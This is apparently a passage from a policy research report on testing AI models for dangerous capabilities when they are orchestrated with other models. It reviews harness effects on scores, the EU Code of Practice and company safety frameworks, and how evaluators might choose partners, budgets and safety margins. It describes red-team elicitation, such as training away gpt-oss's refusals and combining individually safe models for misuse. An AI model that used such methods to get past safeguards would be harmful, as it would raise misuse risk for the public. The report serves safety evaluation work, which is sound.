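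The foundation treats the Standard score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% score is more useful for estimating what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's features. The 37-point gap between the two scores is nearly twice what Land's system gained over GPT-5.2, and it did not come from adding a second model.

Tools also change scores. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 23.4% to 35.1% when Su and colleagues added search and a code interpreter. Connecting a coordinator and several other models added only another 2 points. Even small differences in setup can change a score by more than an assembly does. OpenAI's score for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench was 6.5 points higher than the one Su and colleagues measured, while their assembly beat GPT-5 by 2.5 points.

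Scores also depend on how a problem is presented to the model. Land tried nine ways of writing the puzzle grids as text and found that poor choices lowered performance by about 10%. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because the models processed exact pictures as tables of numbers and relied less on shapes.

On one puzzle, 7 of 10 attempts from a picture were right, compared with 1 of 8 from text and none of the 11 that wrote a program. On another, only attempts that wrote a program were right. Land's system made all 29 attempts on 130 of the public test grids. Attempts from pictures or programs solved 24 grids that no attempt from text solved. Part of that difference comes from the larger number of picture and program attempts, but an evaluator who tested these models only with text could easily miss some of their abilities.

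Limits on answer length can matter even more. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues capped each model's output at 4,096 tokens, and TRINITY scored 61.5% on LiveCodeBench. When they removed the cap without retraining the coordinator, the score rose to 86.2%. That 25-point increase is about ten times TRINITY's advantage over GPT-5 without the cap. Allowing up to six turns instead of two added another 4 points.

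### Gaining points and crossing a threshold

A system crosses a threshold that its components miss only if the threshold is above the best component's score and no higher than the system's own, so a system can gain points without crossing one. On ARC-AGI-2, Land's system would cross any threshold from 53% to 72.9% that its listed components miss. On Humanity's Last Exam, Orchestrator-8B would cross a threshold that its components miss only if that threshold fell between 35.1% and 37.1%.

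Small gains per step can compound on long tasks. If a task had five independent steps and each system completed each step at its SWE-Bench Pro success rate, Claude Opus 4.8 would finish the task 16% of the time and Fugu-Ultra 22% of the time. Both rates are well below a 50% threshold.

The experiments provide less evidence about combining models that each fall below a threshold. Land's system, TRINITY's best result and Fugu all use leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% with access to OpenAI's GPT-5. Under any sensible threshold, the developers of those leading models would have to assess them whether or not someone later connected them.

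TRINITY's open-weight models are closer to A and B. The largest have 32 billion parameters and, by the usual approximation, would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so they are probably below it. The best of the open-weight models scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The corresponding scores on a 2025 mathematics competition were 30% and 47%. These tests used the 4,096-token cap, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

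Xu and colleagues did not report results for an assembly of the open-weight models alone. Such an assembly would have to gain about 16 points on each of these tests to match the best frontier model. Mixing models in TRINITY added about 4 points on average, with a loss on one benchmark. Mixing alone would therefore probably not be enough, but making many attempts and choosing among them with a good selector might be, as it seems to have been for Land.

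Kim and colleagues' financial tests provide the best evidence that weaker models could cross a threshold together. Their sample included small models such as GPT-5-nano, and the average score rose by 28 points when agents worked under a coordinator. With a threshold of 50%, the average single agent would fall below it and the average team would pass. In their planning tests, however, scores fell by almost 40 points in the worst case, so a gain on one kind of task is a poor guide to the result on another.

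None of these experiments compares an assembly with its components on a dangerous capability. Sakana's announcement quotes a security engineer who says Fugu carried out a full security assessment from a single instruction, but it does not say whether Claude Opus 4.8 could have done the same alone. Researchers have reported that people can deliberately combine models to produce unsafe outcomes, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* notes.

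The two-model assistant would gain 20 points from perfect routing because the example gives A and B very different strengths. The real general-purpose models in TRINITY and Fugu-Ultra are more alike, and combining them scored 4 or 5 points higher than the best all-round component alone. With a gain of that size, an assistant built from two models that each score 60 would miss the threshold of 70. Better tools or more attempts could bring it to 70, but the same changes might also bring A or B alone to 70.

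## What do current rules tell evaluators to assume about the configuration?

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points depending on the harness, so a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities must first decide what system to test it in. Current rules leave much of that decision to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice requires tests that match how people are likely to use or misuse a model, and Google DeepMind aims to test the systems that people will probably build with its models. Neither document expressly requires a developer to test its model together with other developers' models, though the Code comes close to requiring this when the developer already knows that people combine them.

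### Whom the EU's Code covers

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give the most detailed instructions, in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). The chapter describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Providers choose whether to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

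The chapter does not apply to A or B as described so far. Suppose instead that A had taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with the same test scores, and that its developer had signed the Code, while B remained below the threshold. Several provisions in different parts of the chapter would then determine whether the developer had to test A with B.

Recital (b), in the preamble, limits the chapter to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But under the same recital, the assessment of a model should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when people use it. Samwald and colleagues explain that these things affect what the model does in the world. Much of the evidence about a model therefore has to come from the systems that use it.

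The glossary makes the distinction even less clear, because one model can have many versions, including versions with access to different tools. A with web search and A without it are therefore two versions of A. If B counts as a tool, A connected to B is arguably a third.

### Matching the harness to users and attackers

Appendix 3.2 of the Code contains the standard for elicitation. Evaluators must use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of missing an ability. Examples include changing the inference compute, scaffolding, tools and prompts, or fine-tuning the model. The elicitation must also meet two minimum requirements:

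- It must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".
- It must "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools. The developer works out this context from the integrations it plans or is considering. It also takes account of integrations that people already use for similar models, if it knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

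The appendix does not mention other developers' models, but elsewhere Samwald and colleagues list "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" as a possible source of systemic risk. In the glossary, "AI model" also covers models without systemic risk, so B qualifies even though it is below the threshold. If A's developer plans a product in which A sends chemistry questions to B, then B is a tool in A's expected context of use. A test that gave A no help with chemistry would not match that context.

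The evaluations have to cover a model's effects and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities, and the Code lists access to other models as an affordance. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The case for testing A with B is therefore fairly strong here, although a developer could object that B's chemistry is not one of A's capabilities. The case also depends on reading several provisions together.

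Even on this reading, the developer would not have to use B itself. The example in the appendix calls for "equivalent" scaffolding or tools, so another chemistry model about as strong as B would probably do, including one of the developer's own. Using a substitute makes the test easier to arrange, since the developer might not have access to a competitor's model before release, but it could also hide problems that occur only when A and B work together.

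The answer is less clear if a third party builds the assistant and A's developer has never heard of it. The developer has to consider existing integrations of similar models only if it knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. Sakana AI publicly sells a product that coordinates models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so developers of comparable models would find it hard to claim ignorance of this kind of integration. A company that offers its model only through its own service might be able to restrict such uses, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

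The requirement on misuse applies whether or not A and B are already integrated. If a plausible attacker could download B and connect it to A, the evaluators should be able to do the same. The developer writes the risk scenario, which determines how capable an attacker they assume. For model theft, Samwald and colleagues describe one type of attacker as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but they give no such description of people who might misuse a model. A hundredth of that budget would pay for several full runs of Land's puzzle solver, which cost about $2,400 each. But if the scenario involves one novice typing questions into a chat window, a much simpler harness would meet the requirement.

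Measure 3.1 gives developers another reason to consider B. It requires them to gather information that is not specific to their own model, for example through market analyses of what other models can do. Under Measure 3.2, they must use this information when designing their evaluations. A developer that finds a free model with a score of 80 in chemistry therefore has good reason to test what A can do with it. However, developers don't have to use market analysis, and they may gather only as much information as is appropriate for the risk.

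Time limits how many configurations evaluators can test. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The simple pipeline described earlier, which looks up documents and answers questions, had 480 configurations. Testing them all in 20 days would mean finishing 24 a day, so evaluators have to choose which ones to test.

### Safety margins and new tests after release

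Signatories must divide each major systemic risk into tiers based mainly on model capabilities, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to leave a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out an ability, and for safeguards that people get around. The size of the margin only has to be "appropriate".

The invented test for the two-model assistant shows how much the size of the margin matters. A scores 60 and the threshold is 70. With a margin of 5 points, the developer accepts any model below 65, so A passes. That margin would cover a gain like Fugu-Ultra's, about 4 points over its best all-round component, but not the 20 points that perfect routing adds in the example. A margin of 20 would cover those points, but the developer could then accept only models that score below 50 alone.

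A developer that cannot set a sufficient margin in advance can test again when something changes. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute, inference compute or a model's affordances. These tests do not have to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2, so they may use a simple harness and miss capabilities that a better one would reveal.

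A signatory must do a new full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Measure 7.6 lists examples that apply directly to orchestrated systems, such as the model gaining access to more tools or inference compute, changes in how it is integrated into AI systems, and new evidence that earlier tests were a poor guide to real use. The signatory must finish the assessment before releasing any deliberate change to the model. If someone else creates the new situation, the signatory should update its report within a reasonable time after learning of it.

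The reporting rules let a developer account for outside models. Before release, the developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A's developer could write that its case would fail if people could connect A to a strong, freely available chemistry model. When B appears, that condition is met, which is one of the listed grounds for an update. However, the developer decides which conditions to report, subject to questions from the AI Office.

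Companies that build the whole system have somewhat clearer duties. If a signatory sells a product that contains its own model, it must monitor the model as part of that product. A signatory may also write one report for several models if it cannot explain the assessment of one without the others (Samwald et al.). This would suit a company that runs two models with systemic risk side by side, but it is optional.

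One exemption could reduce testing of a model that is useful as a component. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. Suppose these two models and a third, B, each score 60%. The reference model solves the same tasks as B, while the new model solves every task that B fails. With a perfect selector, B and the reference model together solve 60% of the tasks, but B and the new model solve 100%. A developer that knew about this difference and foresaw a material increase in risk could not use the exemption, but it would not learn about the difference from the average scores.

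### Google DeepMind's framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the company's policy for severe risks. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, covers risks that are significant but not severe.

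Google DeepMind's policy describes critical levels as points where "frontier AI models or systems" could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. That wording covers the two-model assistant. But the company sets each level by identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to cause such harm, and it assesses one model at a time. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm.

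This reasoning can fail when the model is one component of a larger system, as in Spera's example of two agents that can reach a forbidden goal together but not alone. The conclusion that such a model is safe depends on whether evaluators tested it in the systems where it could contribute to harm.

Google DeepMind seeks to test its models with appropriate scaffolding, inference compute and "other augmentations", so that it also assesses the systems people will likely build with them. The threat scenarios for each threshold determine which systems are relevant. If the company thought an attacker would probably combine Gemini with a specialist chemistry model, its evaluators would have good reason to test the two together. But the company decides what is likely, and its policy does not require tests with other developers' models.

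The company sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to leave room for later improvement. An alert means a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up, but it does not publish a fixed margin. The buffer is mainly for new versions of the company's own models, but a third party can connect two existing models in an afternoon.

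The rules on when to test also focus on model versions. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups. It assesses a later version if the model has gained enough capability to weaken the case for accepting the risk. It typically checks for such gains after post-training, the training that follows the main run. A new harness leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not normally prompt this check.

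The table applies the EU's Code and Google DeepMind's policy to four events after A's release.

| Event | Under the EU's Code | Under Google DeepMind's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's developer trains A further | New assessment before release if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk | Check for gains in capability, then a full assessment if they are large enough |
| A's developer gives A access to B | The same, since new tools are a listed example | No specific trigger for a new tool |
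| A third party connects A to B | Update within a reasonable time after the developer learns of it, if it undermines the case | No specific trigger, but monitoring after release can lead to further analysis |
| Another company releases B | Update if B's release undermines the case | Possibly more frequent tests, if the pace of progress makes the buffer too small |

Google DeepMind's policy refers to other companies' models mainly when the company decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If another public model is similarly capable and has weak safeguards, the policy treats the extra risk from releasing one more such model as probably low. This makes sense when the two models are substitutes, because a second chemistry model adds little risk if attackers already have one that is just as good.

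Models can also complement each other, which has the opposite effect. A public chemistry model makes a strong programming model more dangerous if an attack requires both. The policy has no matching provision for raising the estimated risk because of another company's model. An evaluator who considered other models only at this stage could therefore find reasons to relax safeguards without looking for reasons to strengthen them.

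The policy's section on AI research comes closest to treating several models as one system. Google DeepMind expects faster progress to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from any one model. It concludes that stealing a single model's weights would do less damage, which is a reason against the costliest security measures. That conclusion is reasonable if a thief cannot obtain the rest of the system, but weaker if open-weight models can replace most of the missing parts.

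### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, sets thresholds for "AI systems". One covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold for novel weapons also begins with "AI systems" but then describes what a well-resourced team could do "using the model". The wording leaves unclear whether an evaluator should compare A or the whole assistant with the threshold.

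The description of the team is more helpful. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. Such a team could easily connect several models, so a realistic test would allow that. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that someone has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe and leaves them free to choose the evidence. The thresholds do not specify a harness or require tests with other developers' models.

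Google DeepMind and Anthropic both compare a model's help with what people could do without recent AI. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for its misuse thresholds, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023 for novel weapons. Evaluators therefore should not subtract the help that people already get from other current models. If they test a model together with a second one, the pair's whole ability counts, but the baselines don't determine whether the second model belongs in the test.

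The thresholds for automated AI research depend much less on an assumed harness. One of Google DeepMind's levels applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its usual pace and automation is a plausible cause. A company can look for this speedup in its own work, where the configuration is whatever its staff use, including any outside models.

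Companies can't use that approach for weapons, because they can't wait to see whether attackers succeed. Google DeepMind says its evaluations have to be conservative because others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk. For AI research, it does not expect others to try much harder than it does.

Anthropic's earlier experience shows how hard it is to set a numerical margin. Its policy once referred to a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for models to become more capable as they grew. In an October 2024 review, kept in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It lacked techniques to predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. The buffer was meant for growth in a single model,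 which is probably easier to predict than the effect of combining it with models that other companies have yet to release.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track new AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on compliance with the EU's Code and California's law, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI applied the framework to a single model, Astra, and concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

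Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it provides some margin without specifying its size. The size of that margin depends on how good the harness was in the tests used to make the judgement.

### What developers report testing

In *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* (November 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, checked what eight developers had reported about elicitation against the Code's Appendix 3.2. It found relevant details for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

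Anthropic reported using tools and agentic harnesses in its weapons tests, and a code editor and a terminal in its cyber tests. It revised prompts after studying failures, and used versions of the model trained to help without the usual refusals. OpenAI reported using tools and repeated attempts in its cyber tests. It also applied scaffolding and special training "where relevant" but did not specify which evaluations used them, so outsiders cannot tell which harness produced a particular GPT-5 result. Google DeepMind reported using harnesses with loops in which the model reviews its own work.

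The number of attempts also varied widely. Anthropic gave the model 5 attempts in a test of written virology answers, OpenAI gave it 12 in some cyber tests, and Google DeepMind gave it between 10 and 50 in others. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 41% with 5 attempts, 72% with 12 and over 99% with 50. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts before they compare results. Because the tests differed, these numbers are not evidence that one company was more thorough than another.

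Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds suits many cyber exercises, where the model has to find a hidden piece of text that proves it broke in. For the virology answers, this method gives only an upper estimate of what a person without a selector would get from the model.

Evaluators can divide a fixed time budget in different ways. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's report mentioned both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for AI research tasks, each totaling about 32 hours. Many short runs give the model more chances at an easy task, while long runs let it finish a task that takes more than 45 minutes.

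Developers have sometimes left out techniques that need only one model and are much easier to arrange than a test with a competitor's model. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used best-of-N, where the model tries several times and the evaluator keeps the best answer. Some had not used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

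None of the techniques the comparison lists for the three companies involves another developer's model. The companies may have run such tests without reporting them, and the comparison covers models from 2025. But the publicly reported tests it describes gave one company's model better prompts, more tools and more attempts, which would not show what A could do with B's chemistry.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for the other five developers' models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. These developers may have done such work without reporting it, and the Code binds only companies that signed it. But Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are open-weight models, so a third party choosing components for an assistant could pick one whose developer had published nothing about what it can do in a good harness.

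## Which configurations should an evaluator test before a model is released?

Current rules let developers choose most of the configurations they test. A sensible choice depends largely on whether they can withdraw the model later. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can begin with fairly narrow tests and react when customers build something unexpected. Before an open-weight release, the evaluator also has to consider what people could do by combining the model with other models. Nobody can test every combination, so a practical evaluation would pair the new model with a few public models that are strong where it is weak, on a budget that a plausible attacker could afford.

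In the two-model assistant, suppose that A's weights are already public and B's developer is deciding whether to publish B's.

### From the model alone to anything people might build

Testing B alone takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to repeat. B scores 60, below the hypothetical threshold of 70, so it passes. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that relying on tests of individual models can understate the risk, because models in real systems often interact with others. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, involved many interacting agents, which tests of a single agent do not reproduce.

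Testing the product as shipped, with its standing instructions, tools and safety filters, gives a good picture of what ordinary customers of a hosted model can do. It is a poor guide to an open-weight release, because people can remove the filters and retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

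An evaluator could instead test B in the best harness that anyone can download. This requires no guesses about attackers, and others can repeat the test if they know which version the evaluator used. However, the harness with the best benchmark score may not be the best one for a dangerous task, and someone may soon publish a better one.

Another approach is to decide who might misuse B and build what that person could build. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how twelve developers' safety policies describe possible attackers. Magic, an AI company, describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon's description is only "a non-subject matter expert". An evaluator could use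 Magic's description to work out how many attempts to allow, but Amazon's gives no budget or deadline. This approach's main weakness is that the description may be wrong. A real attacker may also need less skill than the evaluator assumed if someone else has published a finished system.

Testing B with the best available partners would show that it works well with A. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that testing models one at a time is inadequate and that any new model release is a reason to test again. The objections are that there are too many combinations to test and that almost any model might look dangerous when paired with a strong enough partner.

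The widest assumption covers whatever people may build while copies of B remain in use. Suppose a future model scores 95 on programming and 40 on chemistry. With a router that is 90% accurate, it and B would score about 83, compared with 76 for A and B. An evaluator can't test that pairing today and can only allow for it with a safety margin, but a margin for every conceivable partner would have no upper limit. The future model's developer should arguably be responsible for the extra 7 points, since B was already public when that developer chose to release its own model.

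### Why open weights call for wider assumptions

Suppose a strong programming model appears six months after B's release. If B's developer hosts B, it can test the two together and then add filters, restrict access or, as Raman and colleagues point out, withdraw B very quickly. If B's weights are public, the developer can run the same test but can't take B back from the people who have it. An evaluator therefore has to do some work before an open-weight release that could wait until later if the model were hosted.

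A developer that hosts B may be able to correct a mistake by withdrawing it, but this protection is only partial. The developer has to notice that people are using B in a dangerous system, and withdrawing B does not remove any answers they have saved.

Open weights also reach people with very different skills. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides them into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A release reaches all four at once, and they can help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A team could build and publish an orchestrated system in the same way. An evaluator should therefore estimate the cost of building a system separately from the cost of running it, since only the first builder pays for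 the engineering.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend setting misuse thresholds at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but they do not say how much lower. Raman and colleagues give the example of setting the threshold for weapons halfway to the level of a human expert.

Partners can also weaken one of the most durable safeguards for open weights, which is filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that filtering holds up much better against later retraining than safeguards added after training, but they note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. If A's developer had filtered out chemistry, the coordinator could paste B's answers into A's prompt. An evaluator who relies on filtering should test the model with a partner that has the missing knowledge.

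A staged release gives evaluators more time. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. While a model is available only as a service, the developer can see which tools and harnesses customers use with it and can still decide not to publish the weights.

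### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how thoroughly a developer can test one model, and what it can still miss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

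Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not train a similar model from scratch. To simulate the attack, the researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to stop gpt-oss refusing requests and to improve it in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included web browsing and finding errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols.

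On the four in-house biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level, and its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below it too. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

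The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Training on worked examples, or having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most 4 points.

This was a demanding test of a single model, but the other models in it served mainly for comparison. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that combining gpt-oss with other language models, or using a harness that delegates tasks to sub-agents, could have raised its scores. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated gpt-oss's lead. That error is on the cautious side when the question is how far one model is ahead of another. But the comparison can't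 show whether gpt-oss solves tasks that its rivals fail, which would make it a useful partner for them.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose a system has three roles (planning, doing the work and checking it), and the new model fills one of them. Two different models from a pool of 20 public ones fill the others. The number of ways to assign the roles is

3 × 20 × 19 = 1,140

Testing them all would cost about $2.7 million if each full run cost about $2,400, as it did for Land's puzzle solver. Trying five sets of prompts and four computing budgets for each would raise the number of configurations to 22,800. Using 40 public models instead of 20 would give 4,680 role assignments, and using five roles with 20 public models would give 581,400.

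Testing more configurations also makes the highest score less reliable. If all 1,140 assignments were equally good, but each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average because the evaluator would be picking the luckiest result. An evaluator who searches many configurations should test the best few again on new tasks before comparing them with a threshold.

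### Choosing the attacker and the budget

A manageable evaluation starts with a few threat scenarios. Koessler and colleagues think mapping every path to harm is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, and suggest focusing on a small number of key scenarios at first. For an orchestrated system, each scenario should list the steps an attacker has to complete, because these determine which partner models matter. If a scenario has one chemistry step and one programming step, B's evaluator has a clear reason to look for models that are good at programming.

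The evaluator should then write down the attacker's resources before seeing any results. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, existing equipment and facilities, money, and time. He compares recording them in advance to medical researchers registering their analysis before a trial. This prevents the evaluator from deciding, after an expensive configuration produces a worrying score, that attackers would lack the money or time to use it.

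Historical cases can help an evaluator set a test's budget and time limit. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 money. In a separate dataset of terrorism cases in the United States, the middle half took between 20 and about 95 days to plan. An evaluator could reasonably start with $50,000 and three months, then repeat the test with $1 million if the scenario involves mass casualties. Past attackers did not have current AI models, so these cases are only a rough guide to how future attackers will spend their money.

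At $3 per million output tokens, the price Zhang gives for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 as of April 2026, a budget of $50,000 buys about 17 billion tokens. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. At the same price, if each attempt used 100,000 output tokens, 367 attempts would cost about $110. That cost would not stop an attacker, but the risk of detection might. Wallace and colleagues think that so many attempts are feasible when someone is searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

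### Choosing partners

The best partner for a model may score lower than other candidates. Suppose two more models, C and D, were public alongside A. The table shows how each would perform when paired with B if a 90% accurate router sent every question to one model in the pair.

| Partner | Programming | Chemistry | Partner's average | Average with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 76 |
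| C | 55 | 75 | 65 | 66.5 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 68 |

C is the strongest model on its own but the weakest partner for B, because both are good at chemistry. An evaluator who chose partners by leaderboard rank would test B with C, get a score of 66.5 and conclude that B was below the threshold.

To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can run B and each of the 20 public models alone on the same tasks, for a total of 21 runs, and record which tasks each one solves. The most promising partners are the models that solve the most tasks B fails. If the evaluator picks three of them, there are only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to fill the three roles.

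This method can miss a model that is useful for coordinating or checking but poor at answering. The model that NVIDIA turned into Orchestrator-8B, for example, scored only 3% alone on Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator should add a good coordinator and a good checker to the shortlist, even if they solve few tasks themselves. Trying a few random assignments would also be sensible. If one of them beats everything on the shortlist, the method of choosing partners needs improvement.

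Evaluators can also give several models to human participants and let them decide which to use. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions with access to several leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They were about four times as accurate as novices who had only an internet search. This setup is closer than an automated system to what an attacker without programming skills would do. But because the comparison group had no AI models, the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from having several models instead of one.

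### Choosing a selector and the amount of computation

The evaluator should choose among attempts using a selector that the attacker in the scenario could have. If the attacker can check every attempt, as with many software exploits, the evaluator can count a task as solved when any attempt works. Otherwise, the evaluator should score only the answer the selector picks. Reporting both figures would show readers how much the result depends on the selector.

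Evaluators should also increase the inference compute until scores level off or the attacker's budget runs out. Zhang reports that the UK AI Security Institute found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger token budgets, which suggests that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what attackers could do. More compute does not always help, however. Wallace and colleagues found that having gpt-oss answer multiple-choice biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its score.

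Scores can also appear to level off and then rise again. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 1% chance in the other half. With a perfect selector and independent attempts, its expected scores are as follows.

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 49% |
| 8 | 54% |
| 16 | 57% |
| 64 | 74% |
| 256 | 96% |

A small gain from extra attempts doesn't show that further attempts won't help. Going from 8 to 16 attempts adds less than 4 points because the model has already solved the easy tasks, but with 256 attempts it solves nearly everything. If an attacker can make 256 attempts, the evaluator should either run that many or estimate the per-attempt success rate on each task and calculate the result for 256. A task with no successes in 16 attempts could easily have a success rate of 1%, because a model with that rate fails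 all 16 about 85% of the time.

### Leaving a margin and deciding when to test again

Even a well-designed test has random error, which the safety margin should cover. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the upper end of the confidence interval, rather than the average, with the threshold, and testing more if the interval overlaps the threshold. For example, if B and a partner answer 66% of 270 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 72%, which includes the 70% threshold. With the same score on 1,080 questions, the interval would be about 63% to 69%, just below the threshold.

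The margin should also allow for better partners that may appear after the release. An evaluator can estimate this by testing B with the best partners available a year ago and with today's. If the score rose by 6 points, a margin of 6 points for the coming year is a reasonable start. This assumes that partners will keep improving at about the same rate, which is far from certain. People can keep using open weights for years, so a one-year margin is only a minimum.

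Some events should lead to a new test. Tse and colleagues list changes to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools, agent abilities and release method, most of which the developer makes. For a model that people may use as a component, the list should also include a new public model that is strong where this one is weak, a much better public harness, a large fall in the price of computation, and evidence that someone has built a dangerous system with the model.

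B's evaluator doesn't need to repeat the full procedure every time another company publishes a model. If it keeps a record of the tasks B failed, it can run the new model once on those tasks. Repeating the full procedure is worthwhile only if the new model solves many of them or looks useful as a coordinator or checker.

When B's weights are already public, a worrying result can still be useful even though the developer cannot withdraw them. Companies that host copies can learn of the risk, defenders can prepare for it, and other developers have a reason to be careful with their next release. Tse and colleagues likewise say that if a public model poses an unacceptable risk, the wider community of developers, hosts and users has to respond.

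### Reporting what the tests left out

A developer that has tested 18 of 1,140 role assignments should not present the result as evidence about all of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Three of these assumptions apply to any test of an existing model:

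- the evaluators considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones;
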